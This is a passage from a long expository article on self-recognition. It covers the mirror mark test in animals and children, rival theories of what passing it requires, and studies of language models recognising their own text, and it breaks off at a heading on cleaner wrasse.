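# Self-recognition and its components: what behavioural tests show in animals, humans and AI systems

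## What self-recognition is and what it would mean to divide it

Self-recognition is the ability to tell that something one perceives, such as a reflection, a smell or a passage of text, is oneself or one's own. Psychologists have mostly studied it with mirrors. Around 1970 Gordon Gallup, who worked with chimpanzees, and Beulah Amsterdam, who worked with small children, independently devised the same test, in which the experimenter puts a spot of colour on the subject's face and watches how the subject behaves in front of a mirror. Researchers have since tried the test, or versions of it, on elephants, dolphins, magpies, fish, robots and AI models. They still disagree about what passing it shows, and part of the disagreement is over whether self-recognition is a single ability.

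In Gallup's original experiment, which Gallup, Anderson and Shillito describe in *The Mirror Test*, chimpanzees spent ten days with a full-length mirror outside their cages. At first they made social displays at the reflection, as if it were another chimpanzee. After a few days they used the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised each animal and dyed a red mark on the brow above one eye and on the top half of the opposite ear. After waking, the chimpanzees rarely touched the marks until the mirror was back. They then used their reflections to guide their fingers to the marks, and some sniffed their fingers afterwards.

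To touch that spot, the chimpanzee has to look at the mirror and keep looking without treating the face in it as a rival. It has to see that the red patch does not belong there, which requires some expectation of what the face should look like. It has to connect the face with its own body, perhaps because the face moves whenever the chimpanzee does. It has to work out from the reflection alone where the patch is on its own head. It also has to care enough about the patch to reach for it, and have a hand to reach with.

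Even so, the touch does not strictly prove that the chimpanzee took the reflection to be itself. As the philosopher Boyle points out in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*, an animal might see a marked stranger, wonder whether it has a mark too, and check.

Writers often conflate self-recognition with self-awareness and with having a self-concept. DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, describes a common assumption that self-awareness is one phenomenon and that the mirror is a good test for it. In Gallup's usage, self-awareness at its most basic is the ability to become the object of one's own attention. On that definition, an animal that recognises itself is almost automatically self-aware, provided it attends to the reflection *as* itself. A robin attacking its reflection in a window pane is also attending to itself, but without recognising that it is doing so. A self-concept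 is a good deal more. Boyle takes it to be a flexible representation of oneself that can combine with many other thoughts and can come to mind without a prompt. Gallup's version adds a sense of being an agent and of continuing through time, though it is hard to see why finding a spot on one's ear should require a sense of continuing through time.

Consciousness, in the sense of having experiences at all, is even more distant from self-recognition. Schilhab (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Mirror self-recognition*, reports that researchers have widely used the mark test as a benchmark for separating conscious from non-conscious species, and that the practice remains controversial. The dolphin study *Through the looking glass* claims a positive result for its animals but denies that recognising oneself in a mirror must imply full self-awareness or consciousness. Researchers also disagree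 about whether self-awareness depends on self-recognition or the reverse. The bonobo study *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* reports that self-awareness is generally accepted to presuppose recognition of one's own body. Gallup and colleagues hold instead that an animal needs a sense of self before it can work out whose face is in the mirror.

### Simple and full self-recognition

Simple self-recognition means responding differently to one's own signals or products than to those of others. The subject does not have to represent its own signals or products as "me" or "mine", and some subjects give no sign that they do. Full self-recognition means identifying what one perceives as oneself and using that to guide behaviour towards oneself.

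Brown capuchin monkeys illustrate the simple kind. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal (2019) describes an experiment in which capuchins faced a mirror, a familiar monkey or a stranger. Females made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflection than with a stranger, and males about 11 times more. The difference appeared at first exposure, so the monkeys did not learn it during the experiment. But unlike Gallup's chimpanzees, capuchins do not go on to use the mirror to inspect themselves.

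Language models offer a parallel. They write by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model's entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how widely it spreads those probabilities. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the others'. This difference in response involves no claim of authorship. When asked, models could also report that someone else's words had been placed in their turn of the conversation, which Asvin G. and Lindsey trace to a different mechanism. For a system that deals only in text, such a report is the closest equivalent to reaching for the mark. It is weaker evidence, though, because a model can also answer correctly by claiming whichever text looks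 better, a habit that St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) call the quality heuristic in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*.

Even a very short program can have the simple kind of self-recognition. A commenter on a LessWrong forum post, also called *The Mirror Test*, imagines a Python program that prints a sentence and, if the user types the same sentence back, prints a message saying that it just wrote that sentence. The program reliably identifies its own output but has no model of itself.

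"Simple" and "full" are working labels, because the literature has no settled terms for the contrast and what one team calls basic another calls full. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, contrast "full visual self-recognition" in baboons with an intermediate form of self–other distinction. A study of a man with extensive brain damage, *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, classes the mirror task as "basic self-recognition", although the man wiped make-up off his nose at the mirror and said "that's me" when he saw his reflection.

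The closest philosophical parallel to simple and full self-recognition is Boyle's distinction between subjective and objective self-awareness. Someone who feels hungry cannot be right that somebody is hungry but wrong about who it is. Someone who sees an angry face on a live video feed of a crowd and concludes "I'm angry" can make that mistake, because the conclusion depends on a further step, "that's me". Boyle calls the first kind of thought subjective and the second, which involves self-identification, objective. Full self-recognition needs the objective kind. Simple self-recognition matches the subjective kind less closely, because a scent or a paragraph, unlike a pang of hunger, could have come from somebody else.

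Among AI tests, *AwarenessBench* (2026) comes nearest to dividing self-recognition into components. The model sees two texts, one written by a human and one by the model itself, labelled as the work of Entity 1 and Entity 2. In the "groups" sub-task, it matches new texts to the two entities. In the "who" sub-task, it states which entity it is. A model could do well at the "groups" sub-task by comparing styles, without knowing that one of them is its own.

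### The standard mark test

Most of the animal evidence comes from a single procedure, with local variations.

1. The animal gets access to a mirror, typically for several days. de Waal holds that testing should begin only when social reactions to the reflection have given way to self-directed behaviour, such as trying out movements and watching the reflection follow.
2. The experimenter marks a spot that the animal can see only in the mirror, and does so without the animal noticing. Gallup used anaesthesia and a dye with no smell or sting. With the brain-damaged man, the experimenter hid make-up in a facial tissue.
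3. The animal spends a period without the mirror while observers count how often it touches the marked spot. This gives a baseline, and it also reveals whether the animal can feel or smell the mark.
4. The mirror returns and the observers count again.
5. As a further control, some experimenters apply a sham mark, which feels like the real one and has no visible colour. If the animal goes for the sham mark as well, touch may explain its behaviour and sight need not.
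6. The animal passes if the mirror makes the difference.

Authors differ on how much more often the animal must touch the mark when a mirror is present. In Boyle's description, touches with the mirror must significantly outnumber touches without it. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* gives a stricter criterion, that the animal tries to touch or remove the mark *only* when a mirror is present. An animal that occasionally scratches its marked ear without a mirror could meet the first criterion but fail the second.

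Many teams also mark a spot the animal can see without a mirror, such as the wrist or belly, to check that it is interested in marks. Ahmad and colleagues did this with wild baboons in Namibia, shining a laser pointer on their hands and feet in one condition and on their cheeks and ears in the others. De Waal also rules out prior training, especially in the response that counts as a pass.

Gallup meant the mark to confirm what he had already seen the chimpanzees do with the mirror. But Boyle cites work by the psychologist Robert Mitchell suggesting that animals can touch the mark without spontaneously inspecting themselves, and vice versa. The mark test on its own also yields very little information per animal because, as *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons* points out, the result is either a pass or a fail.

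### One ability, more or less of it, or several

There are three competing hypotheses about self-recognition. Gallup holds that a species or an individual either has it or lacks it. De Waal argues that it comes in degrees, and *MirrorBench* (2026) takes a roughly similar approach to testing AI models, using a mirror task with four levels. The third hypothesis is that self-recognition consists of several components, which a subject can have in different combinations. Khvatov (2026) takes this view in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, and proposes replacing the question of whether a species has self-awareness with a profile of what it can do in each respect.

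People who reject the first hypothesis often treat the other two as the same claim, but they predict different results. Suppose that self-recognition comes in degrees, so that each subject has some amount *a* of it, each test has a difficulty *d*, and a subject passes when *a* is at least *d*. If every subject takes an easy test and a hard one, some will fail both, some will pass both and some will pass only the easy one, but none will pass only the hard one. The all-or-nothing hypothesis is stricter. It allows only two values of *a*, so any two tests that really measure self-recognition should give the same result for the same subject.

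Components allow results that a scale forbids. Say that one test requires components A and B while another requires B and C. A subject with A and B passes the first test and fails the second, and a subject with B and C does the reverse. No ranking of the tests by difficulty can accommodate both subjects. But the components have to be distributed in the right way for this to show up. If the hard test needs everything the easy test needs and something more besides, the results will look just like those of a scale. This is why de Waal's own picture, an onion that grows layer upon layer, is less clear than it sounds. Layers are parts. As long as they always arrive in the same order, though, tests will put the animals in a single ranking. (Each component might also come in degrees, which makes matters worse.)

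A test that requires five components at once gives the same zero to a subject with four of them as to a subject with none. We should therefore expect the mark test to show a sharp line between passing and failing under the third hypothesis as well as the first, so such a line does not by itself support the all-or-nothing hypothesis.

Psychologists speak of a dissociation when one ability is present or altered and another is not. For example, a phone with a weak signal might send text messages but drop video calls. This single dissociation does not show that texts and video depend on different equipment, because video may just need more signal. If a second phone carries video calls well but cannot send texts, the two phones together make a double dissociation. Signal strength alone can no longer explain the results, so the second phone must lack something that texting needs and video does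 not.

*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* cites a dissociation between mirror self-recognition and understanding other minds, meaning that each can occur without the other. Children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they pass the Sally–Anne test, which asks whether a child understands that another person can hold a false belief. Some adults with brain damage lose mirror recognition but still understand other minds. These findings separate self-recognition from a related ability, but it would take dissociations *within* self-recognition to show whether it has parts of its own.

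*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model claimed its own text with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88. The model gave almost no probability to having written famous passages it had memorised, such as Shakespeare, even though its entropy on those passages was very low. This is a single dissociation, because it shows that low entropy can occur without a claim of authorship. A double dissociation would also require text that a model correctly claims despite high entropy.

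### Candidate components and performance demands

The table lists the components of self-recognition that could plausibly occur without one another. It also lists performance demands, which are things a test requires that are not part of self-recognition.

| Requirement | Kind | What it consists in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling own signals apart | Component | Responding differently to one's own signals or products than to others' | Capuchins treat their reflection unlike a stranger |
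| Contingency detection | Component | Noticing that what one sees moves when and as one moves | Macaques distinguish a cursor they control from one that moves on its own |
| Mirror correspondence | Component | Understanding that a mirror shows things that are really in front of it | Monkeys find hidden food with a mirror |
| Knowledge of one's appearance | Component | Having an expectation of how one looks, which a mark can violate | Infants do worse at self-recognition after a secret change to their clothing |
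| Self-identification | Component | Thinking "that is me", possibly of the wrong individual | Winnie-the-Pooh learns that the tracks he has been following are his own |
| Attention | Performance demand | Looking at the mirror for long enough | Some animals avoid looking at "another" in the glass |
| Suitable sense | Performance demand | Relying on the sense that the test uses | A visual test may not suit a species that lives by smell |
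| Motivation | Performance demand | Caring about the mark | Some animals may not mind paint on their bodies |
| Means of response | Performance demand | Being able to reach the mark or otherwise respond to it | A fish has no hands |

The list of components is provisional. Khvatov treats appearance and the recognition of one's own signals as separate modules, and adds others for body size, body weight and control over one's actions. Not every theory accepts that passing the mark test requires all five components.

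Performance demands make a failed test harder to interpret than a passed one. A monkey that ignores a mark on its forehead may lack self-identification, or it may not care about marks. AI systems also face performance demands. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) holds that a subject must have both a sense of itself relative to others and a way to express the distinction, and only the first belongs to self-recognition. A subject can also meet the performance demands and still fail. In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in a simulated room where each had to learn its own body colour from a mirror and go to the cube of the same colour. One agent had the mirror in view before its final choice in every episode but still went to the wrong cube in more than 40% of them.

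## Theories of what passing the mark test requires

Each of the main theories of the mark test amounts to a list of abilities that an animal needs to pass. The lists range from little more than the ability to guide one's movements using an unusual view of one's own body to a longer set that includes a concept of oneself as an agent who continues through time.

Monkeys' behaviour is hard to explain with most of the lists of required abilities. Monkeys can use a mirror to find hidden food, and they can learn to guide a hand visible only in the mirror. Boyle describes Japanese macaques that learned, for food rewards, to use a mirror to reach for the right box and press lit keys in the right order, but continued to fail tests of self-recognition. If these macaques have every ability on a theory's list, either the list is too short or a performance demand kept them from passing.

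### Gallup and Savanah: a concept of oneself

Gallup thinks an animal must already have a sense of self to pass the mark test. As Boyle sets out the theory, this includes agency, continuity through time and a sense of identity, which the animal acquires by living with others and learning that it is like them but distinct from them. In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, Gallup presents results with chimpanzees as support for the view that a self-concept develops socially.

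A self-concept of this kind would also help an animal understand others. Gallup and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a person carrying a large box towards a door and goes ahead to open it. The helper has been in that position, and so knows what the other person wants to do but cannot. Gallup therefore expects animals that do not recognise themselves to lack intentional deception, gratitude, sympathy and empathy.

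The macaques fit this theory well, because an animal with no concept of itself could use a mirror to find food and still take its reflection for a stranger. Gallup and colleagues argue by elimination that monkeys fail the mark test because they lack a self. Monkeys understand how the reflected surroundings correspond to the real ones. They touch marks on their wrists and bellies, so they care about marks. They also don't inspect themselves even when mirrors are angled to prevent eye contact with the reflection. But the elimination works only if no smaller deficit could explain the failure, and several of the rival theories are based on one.

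Boyle objects that Gallup's concept is far richer than the task requires. An animal can think about itself without describing itself. The word "I" picks out the speaker without implying that the speaker is a person or has a past. If the animal does need a description, "thing" might be enough. Matching what it feels to what it sees is a mental act, but the animal can do this without thinking about its own mind, much as one can catch a ball without thinking about eyesight. So a mirror gives the animal no reason to think of itself as a mind that continues through time.

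This objection works against continuity. Agency is a better candidate, because an animal that realises it is producing the movements in the mirror has noticed something about its own control. But detecting this contingency is still far from having a concept of agency.

Studies of autistic children, who often have difficulty working out what other people think, bear on whether self-recognition is linked to understanding other minds. Gallup and colleagues report that these children come to recognise themselves late, and that as many as 30 percent never do. However, *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) cites a study in which autistic children began to inspect themselves in mirrors at the usual age. Even by Gallup and colleagues' figures, at least 70 percent do recognise themselves. This is compatible with Gallup's theory, because he claims only that self-awareness puts an individual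 in a position to understand others. A species that understood other minds but could not recognise itself would be stronger evidence against his theory.

Stephane Savanah defended a similar view in two papers, from 2012 and 2013. As Boyle reconstructs his argument, an animal that recognises itself treats the reflection as a symbol that stands for something else. Using a symbol means ascribing a meaning to it, and having concepts consists in being able to ascribe meanings. Concepts also depend on one another, since nobody can have the concept of fire without those of heat and burning. He concludes that anyone who has concepts will have, among them, a concept of oneself as an agent.

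Boyle finds two gaps in this. First, "ascribing a meaning" is ambiguous. A person can classify a canvas as a painting, which takes concepts, or take the painting to stand for a harbour, which takes an understanding of symbols, and can do either without the other. The second gap is in the web. Somebody might connect "blade" with "cut", and "cut" with "action", without realising that actions have agents, let alone that they are one.

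Macaques that use mirrors to find food are a further problem for Savanah. If an animal uses a symbol when it treats its reflection as standing for itself, then a macaque that treats reflected food as standing for real food also uses a symbol. By Savanah's reasoning, the macaque should then have a concept of itself as an agent, which makes it hard to explain why it fails the mark test. Savanah could reply that the macaque has merely learned where to reach when it sees food in the mirror, but a sceptic could then say that a chimpanzee has merely learned where to reach when it sees a red spot there.

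Some accounts treat the reflection as a symbol but don't require a self-concept. Parron (2018), in *Pictorial Competence in Primates*, describes one in which self-recognition means telling one's own body from other objects and reading the reflection as a symbol of it, without self-awareness. Savanah had also criticised Mitchell's theory. In *A Critique of Stephane Savanah's "Mirror Self-recognition and Symbol-mindedness"*, Mitchell (2014) complains that Savanah repeats objections Mitchell had been publishing for two decades, misdescribes Mitchell's theory, and appears to agree with the theory Mitchell actually holds.

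### Heyes: using the mirror without recognising anyone

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubted at first that any ape had passed. Gallup observed his chimpanzees first without a mirror, a few hours after their anaesthetic, and later with one. Heyes (1995) argued in *Self-recognition in primates* that if the chimpanzees were still drowsy in the first period and livelier in the second, they would touch their faces more in front of the mirror by chance. On this hypothesis, a chimpanzee could pass just by recovering from the anaesthetic and touching its face habitually. Chimpanzees do seem to have this habit. One comparison found about six face touches per five minutes in chimpanzees and 0.3 in monkeys, although Suarez and Gallup counted about four in other monkeys.

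The results Heyes collected from other laboratories were also much less dramatic than Gallup's. In one experiment, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. In another, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its mark more when the mirror was there.

Heyes said that comparing touches to the marked brow and ear with touches to the unmarked ones would settle the matter. Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997) made that comparison in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*. According to Gallup and colleagues, the chimpanzees touched the marked features almost exclusively, and only when they could see themselves. Their interest was also strongest just after the mirror appeared and then faded, whereas recovery from an anaesthetic should produce a gradual rise. These results rule out the anaesthetic as a general explanation,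 but they do not make the average effect in the earlier experiments any larger.

Heyes had also argued that even a genuine pass would show much less than Gallup thinks, and this argument does not depend on the anaesthetic. To get information about its body from a mirror, an animal has to learn that what it sees there matches what its body is doing. It can learn this only if it can tell sensations that come from its own body from those that come from elsewhere. Heyes loosely calls this ability a "body concept", and says an animal needs it just as much to walk around without bumping into things, which is not usually taken as evidence of a self-concept.

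The animal must then act on what Heyes calls novel, displaced visual feedback, a view of its body from an unfamiliar position. It does not have to consider why the mirror is informative. Heyes prefers the term "mirror-guided body inspection" to "self-recognition" because an animal could use this information without recognising itself.

Heyes (1996), in a reply to Mitchell also titled *Self-recognition in primates*, treats contingency detection as necessary but not sufficient for passing the mark test. Critics have taken her to mean that a single ability of this kind is sufficient, but she had claimed only that the animal needs to know nothing else *about itself*, which leaves room for other things it must know or be able to do. She calls the use of displaced feedback the "key cognitive requirement" and says that psychologists still have to explain how animals manage it. Infants of five months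 can detect the match between movements they feel and movements they see, but children do not begin to pass the mark test until about 18 months, which would have refuted Heyes if she had held that contingency detection was sufficient.

Boyle still thinks that monkeys count against Heyes's theory, since they already use displaced visual feedback when they steer a cursor on a screen. Heyes could reply in two ways. First, the macaques that guided their hands by mirror had practised for rewards, so the feedback was no longer novel. Second, as Heyes says of infants and monkeys, different subjects may fail the mark test for different reasons. Both answers are fair, but neither explains the contrast between apes and monkeys. Her theory explains well how a chimpanzee could get its finger to the spot, but not why a macaque that has practised guiding its hand by mirror should not do the same.

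### Mitchell, and Suddendorf and Butler: comparing oneself with the image

Robert Mitchell's theory adds a step of reasoning. It relies on kinaesthesia, the sense of how one's own body is positioned and moving, and goes like this:

1. From the feel of its body, the animal forms a visual image of its own outline, which changes as it moves.
2. It sees that the figure in the mirror has the same outline and moves when and as it does.
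3. It understands that a mirror shows things that are really in front of it.
4. It infers that the figure is an image of its own body.

Mitchell calls the ability in the first step kinaesthetic-visual matching. The image it produces may be little more than a silhouette, with no colour or fur, and the animal does not need to think about it.

Monkeys understand mirrors in the way the third step requires, at least where food is concerned. Mitchell must therefore say that they fail the mark test because they lack kinaesthetic-visual matching. Boyle questions this explanation because monkeys can also learn how they look by seeing much of their own bodies. If seeing their bodies does not let them infer "that's me", it is unclear why kinaesthesia would.

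Mitchell could answer that no animal sees its own face directly, so kinaesthesia is the only guide to what the face is doing. That answer does not cover the arms and belly, which a monkey has seen all its life and which also appear in the mirror. The macaques that guided their hands by mirror must also have coupled a felt movement to a seen one, which looks like kinaesthetic-visual matching for at least one limb. Mitchell would have to say that steering an arm by sight falls short of having an image of one's whole body. That may be true, since people can steer a cursor without picturing themselves as the cursor, but checking it would require a test that measures whole-body matching without a mirror.

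Suddendorf and Butler (2013), in *The nature of visual self-recognition*, defend a different theory, based on a suggestion Josef Perner made in 1991. A primary representation tracks how things are. A secondary representation is detached from present reality and can depict the past, the future or something imagined. To recognise herself, a child needs a primary representation of herself as she is, a secondary one of herself as the mirror shows her, and the ability to compare the two.

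On this theory, the primary representation can come from eyesight. The evidence comes from a study in which experimenters secretly changed infants' clothing before the mark test. The infants did worse than usual, but much better once they had seen what they were now wearing. A silhouette based on how one's limbs feel would not include how one's clothes look, so the finding favours Suddendorf and Butler over Mitchell, although Mitchell has criticised the study. Suddendorf and Butler also point out that people's behaviour and brain responses differ depending on whether they see themselves in a mirror, a photograph or a video. They attribute this to perceptual differences between the media and to the viewer's experience with them.

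The macaques are as much a problem for this theory as for Mitchell's. A monkey that uses a mirror to find food seems to relate two representations of the same food, one in the mirror and one in the world. If this takes secondary representation, monkeys have that ability and should be able to use it on themselves. If a simpler skill is enough for food, Suddendorf and Butler need to explain why it would not be enough for one's own body. Boyle asks what is special about applying a general ability to oneself. In a review of research related to consciousness in humans and animals, Wechsler (2019) treats mirror self-recognition and secondary representation as separate topics and leaves the relation between them open.

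### Boyle: identifying oneself with an object

Boyle answers that one of the two things to be matched is unlike anything else the animal has to match. Her argument depends on the subjective kind of first-person thought, which she ascribes to nearly every animal that perceives. A monkey that sees a branch within reach learns that the branch is near *it* without first having to find itself in the scene, because it sees the scene from its own point of view.

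Such thoughts are first-personal because of what they lead to. Thinking "I'm hungry" leads a person to look for food. If Fiona doesn't know that she is Fiona, thinking "Fiona is hungry" may not lead her to look for food. But the "I" in first-personal thoughts doesn't describe the thinker, and the thoughts never represent the thinker as one object among others.

An animal that thinks "That's me" about its reflection links this bare "I" to something it has picked out as an object in the world. When it matches a reflected banana to a real one, it links two representations of the same kind, because both represent objects. But "I" has never represented the animal as an object, and Boyle suggests that matching the reflection to "I" could therefore seem like a category mistake from the animal's point of view. A monkey might match everything else it sees in a mirror to the real thing and still fail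 to recognise itself.

Boyle adds self-identification to the requirements for passing the test, without concluding that the other theories are false. If the animal knows at once that the image in Mitchell's theory is of itself, it can see that the reflection looks like itself, but it still has to conclude that the reflection *is* itself. If working out whose image it is forms part of the matching, then the matching already includes self-identification. Boyle keeps Gallup's idea that self-recognition involves an identity, but takes this to mean only being the same thing, without a sense of continuity or agency. The animal need not have a self-concept, because it might be able to think "that's me" only in front of the mirror.

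This argument succeeds, almost by definition, as an account of what full self-recognition consists in. Taking a reflection for oneself means thinking that it is oneself, and that thought could be wrong if the mirror were a window with a twin behind it. The argument is weaker as an explanation of why monkeys fail the test. Saying that monkeys do not recognise themselves because they cannot identify themselves with an object comes close to repeating that they do not recognise themselves. It would become an explanation if monkeys showed the same inability without a mirror, for instance with tracks they had left themselves.

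The argument also assumes that monkeys have everything else self-recognition requires. Rewarded practice may teach a macaque where to reach when it sees food in a mirror without teaching it what a mirror does. In that case, the macaque lacks mirror correspondence, or has too little of it, and Mitchell's theory can explain its failure without Boyle's addition.

A more basic doubt is whether touching the mark requires a thought about oneself at all. A driver who sees a lorry in the rear-view mirror knows immediately that it is behind her, without reasoning about mirrors or thinking about which car is hers. Practice seems to have made the mirror part of her ordinary view of her surroundings. A chimpanzee that has lived with a mirror for ten days might similarly see a red spot as being on its own brow, without thinking "I am the animal in the mirror". Boyle writes of recognising one's reflection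 for the first time, and that may be the only time an animal needs to identify itself. Heyes would say that it does not need to even then. Gallup gave the mark test after the chimpanzees had grown used to the mirror, so a pass cannot show which view is right.

Boyle's theory is also compatible with either interpretation of the macaque training experiment, so the experiment cannot count for or against it. Some macaques have touched marks at a mirror after long training, a result that Anderson and Gallup dismiss as a simulation of self-recognition. Boyle says that if the evidence holds up, training may be able to produce the form of self-awareness that macaques otherwise lack. If the evidence does not hold up, the macaques still lack it.

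### Is there a break between great apes and other animals?

Gallup and Anderson believe that apes and monkeys differ in kind in their capacity for self-recognition. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup and colleagues call this difference decisive and suggest that it troubles people committed to the idea that species differ only in degree. They hold that every claim of partial self-recognition in monkeys has been flawed, inconclusive or impossible to replicate. They think monkeys take the reflection for another monkey.

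de Waal calls this a "Big Bang" theory of self-awareness. Complex abilities evolve in small steps from simpler ones, he argues, so a sharp line between related species should make us suspicious. He adds evidence that monkeys do not take the reflection for just any other monkey. When a macaque meets a stranger, its heart rate rises and then drops, but in front of a mirror it drops right away. He also thinks that a mark which the animal can feel as well as see can lift a macaque closer to self-recognition, which would be strange if it had no understanding of its reflection to build on.

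Part of this dispute is about what "self-concept" means. De Waal says that all animals need one, because a monkey has to know whether a branch will carry its weight before landing on it. That kind of self-concept is roughly equivalent to Heyes's body concept, and Gallup would not call it a self-concept. Awareness of one's own body could vary gradually across species even if only a few have the thought "that's me".

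Two disagreements remain once the terms are clear. The first is whether untrained monkeys see their reflection as another monkey or as something between another monkey and themselves. De Waal has the better evidence on this, although a calmer heart rate shows simple self-recognition at most. The second is whether the last step to full self-recognition is small. The general point about evolution does not settle this. A slight change in the last missing component could turn a species that always fails into one that sometimes passes. Suddendorf and Butler infer from the pattern among primates that the underlying brain processes evolved 14 to 18 million years ago, in an ancestor that humans share with the other great apes. That date is compatible with either a small step or a large one. Khvatov's modular view also allows a monkey to be ahead of an ape in one respect and behind it in another.

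### Where the theories disagree

In the table below, "open" means that the theory does not depend on the component either way, or that its defenders leave the matter unsettled.

| Theory | Telling own signals apart | Contingency detection | Mirror correspondence | Knowledge of one's appearance | Self-identification | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Open | Yes | Open | Open | Yes | Sense of continuity and agency |
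| Savanah | Open | Open | Yes, with the image as a symbol | Open | Yes | Concept of oneself as an agent |
| Heyes | Yes, for one's own body | Yes | No | Open | No | Use of novel, displaced visual feedback |
| Mitchell | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least an outline | Treated as the result of an inference | Kinaesthetic-visual matching |
| Suddendorf and Butler | Open | Open | Open | Yes | Treated as the result of a comparison | Secondary representation |
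| Boyle | Open | Open | Open | Yes | Yes | Ability to infer or compare, as in the two theories above |

Some of these differences lead to different predictions about what an experiment would find.

| Case | One prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A species understands other minds but fails a fair test of self-recognition | Gallup: this should not occur | Heyes: it could, because the abilities are unrelated |
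| An infant's clothes change without its knowledge | Mitchell, if an outline is enough: no effect on the mark test | Suddendorf and Butler: the infant does worse |
| A monkey steers well by mirror, notices that the reflection moves with it, and cares about the mark | Heyes: it should be able to pass | Boyle: it fails unless it can also identify itself |
| An animal matches felt to seen movement and understands mirrors | Mitchell: it recognises itself | Boyle, if the matching does not include self-identification: it may see only a look-alike |
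| An untrained monkey sees its reflection | Gallup: it reacts as it would to another monkey | de Waal: it reacts differently than it would to a stranger |

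## Mark tests with untrained animals

Gallup's 1970 experiment had a control group of two chimpanzees with no experience of mirrors. He marked them as he had marked the chimpanzees that had lived with a mirror for ten days, and neither inspected its mark during its first 30 minutes in front of one. If seeing a red patch in a mirror were enough to make a chimpanzee touch its face, these two should have touched their marks as well. The others had apparently learned something about the reflection in those ten days. Two animals watched for half an hour are limited evidence, but *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022) identified no better benchmark for animals new to mirrors.

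Many chimpanzees never pass. The same paper puts the pass rate at about 40 percent of 97 chimpanzees, while Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021), in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, count nine out of 92. The figures differ too much to describe the same animals judged in the same way, but in both, most chimpanzees fail. For most other species, the samples are too small for the pass rates to mean much: three of six orangutans, about 30 percent of 15 gorillas, one of three elephants, two of five magpies and all four dolphins. Captivity may also matter. Ahmad and colleagues cite a population of wild chimpanzees that had a large mirror for three years and showed no sign of recognising themselves.

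### The stages of mirror behaviour

Animals that pass tend to go through the same stages first. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, describe three. At first the animal responds to the reflection as if it were another animal, for instance by threatening it, and explores the mirror as an object. It then makes odd, repetitive movements, such as nodding. Researchers interpret these as contingency testing, in which the animal checks whether the reflection does the same. Finally it directs its behaviour at itself and uses the mirror to look at parts of its body it cannot otherwise see.

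Observers have to interpret each movement, and their interpretation sometimes depends on when it occurred, so the stages do not necessarily show components arriving one at a time, with contingency detection early and self-identification last. Maris, one of the belugas, nodded and waggled her head in her early mirror sessions, and Mildener and colleagues scored this as contingency testing. When she made the same movements after other self-directed behaviour had appeared, they scored them as self-directed. These later movements account for 20 of her 68 self-directed events. She had also made four such movements at a clear plastic panel before she saw the mirror, although the panel reflected a little.

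An animal that stops threatening the mirror has not necessarily recognised itself. Two rhesus macaques had got used to a mirror kept in one place, but they became aggressive again as soon as the experimenters moved it to another side of the cage. They had apparently learned to tolerate a strange monkey in that spot.

### Using a mirror without recognising oneself

Monkeys are the clearest evidence that understanding mirrors and recognising oneself are different abilities. Itakura reported in 1987 that Japanese macaques could use a mirror to direct their responses. Macaques that use a mirror to reach for the right box have still failed tests of self-recognition, so they have at least some mirror correspondence without self-identification. Povinelli found in 1989 that Asian elephants used a mirror to discover hidden food but did not seem to recognise themselves. *Rapid self-recognition ability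 in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) lists many other animals that can use mirrors as tools, including grey parrots, pigs, sea lions and capuchins.

The list also wrongly includes Eurasian jays. In the experiment that Sogawa and colleagues cite, jays had to pull whichever of several strings would bring them food. Four birds learned to do this when they could see the food directly, but none could when they had to rely on a mirror.

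That was a demanding test. Baciadonna, Cornero and colleagues (2023), in *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, distinguish four ways of using a mirror, which ask progressively more of the animal:

1. The sight of food in the mirror prompts the animal to start searching.
2. The animal uses the mirror to tell a good object from a bad one, and approaches the good one.
3. The animal works out from the mirror which of several places holds the food.
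4. The animal watches its own movements in the mirror and adjusts them to reach the food.

Grey parrots have managed everything except guiding their movements, which the experimenters did not ask of them. Azure-winged magpies began to search when they saw a treat in the mirror but could not work out where it was. Mirror correspondence therefore seems to come in degrees or to have parts of its own. (Some of the birds' successes may be weaker than they look. Parishar and colleagues cite work with pigeons suggesting that birds in such experiments see the food out of the corner of an eye.)

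Baciadonna and colleagues tested whether jays would take an interest in their reflections. They gave seven jays a choice between nuts in front of a mirror and nuts in front of a wooden board. Over 16 sessions of 15 minutes each, the birds jumped at the mirror five times in total and made 21 repetitive head movements in front of it, 17 of them by a single bird. None preened there. The experimenters then put waxworms, a favourite food, in front of the mirror, under cling film so that the birds would have to stay longer. Four jays took nearly all the waxworms and three took none, but none showed any self-directed behaviour, and the team did not run a mark test. Jays are wary of unfamiliar objects, and the experiments got no further than the performance demand of attention, so the results are weak evidence on whether jays can recognise themselves.

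The macaques show a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require an animal that recognises itself in a mirror but cannot use the mirror to find anything else, and the best candidate so far is a fish.

### Cleaner wrasse

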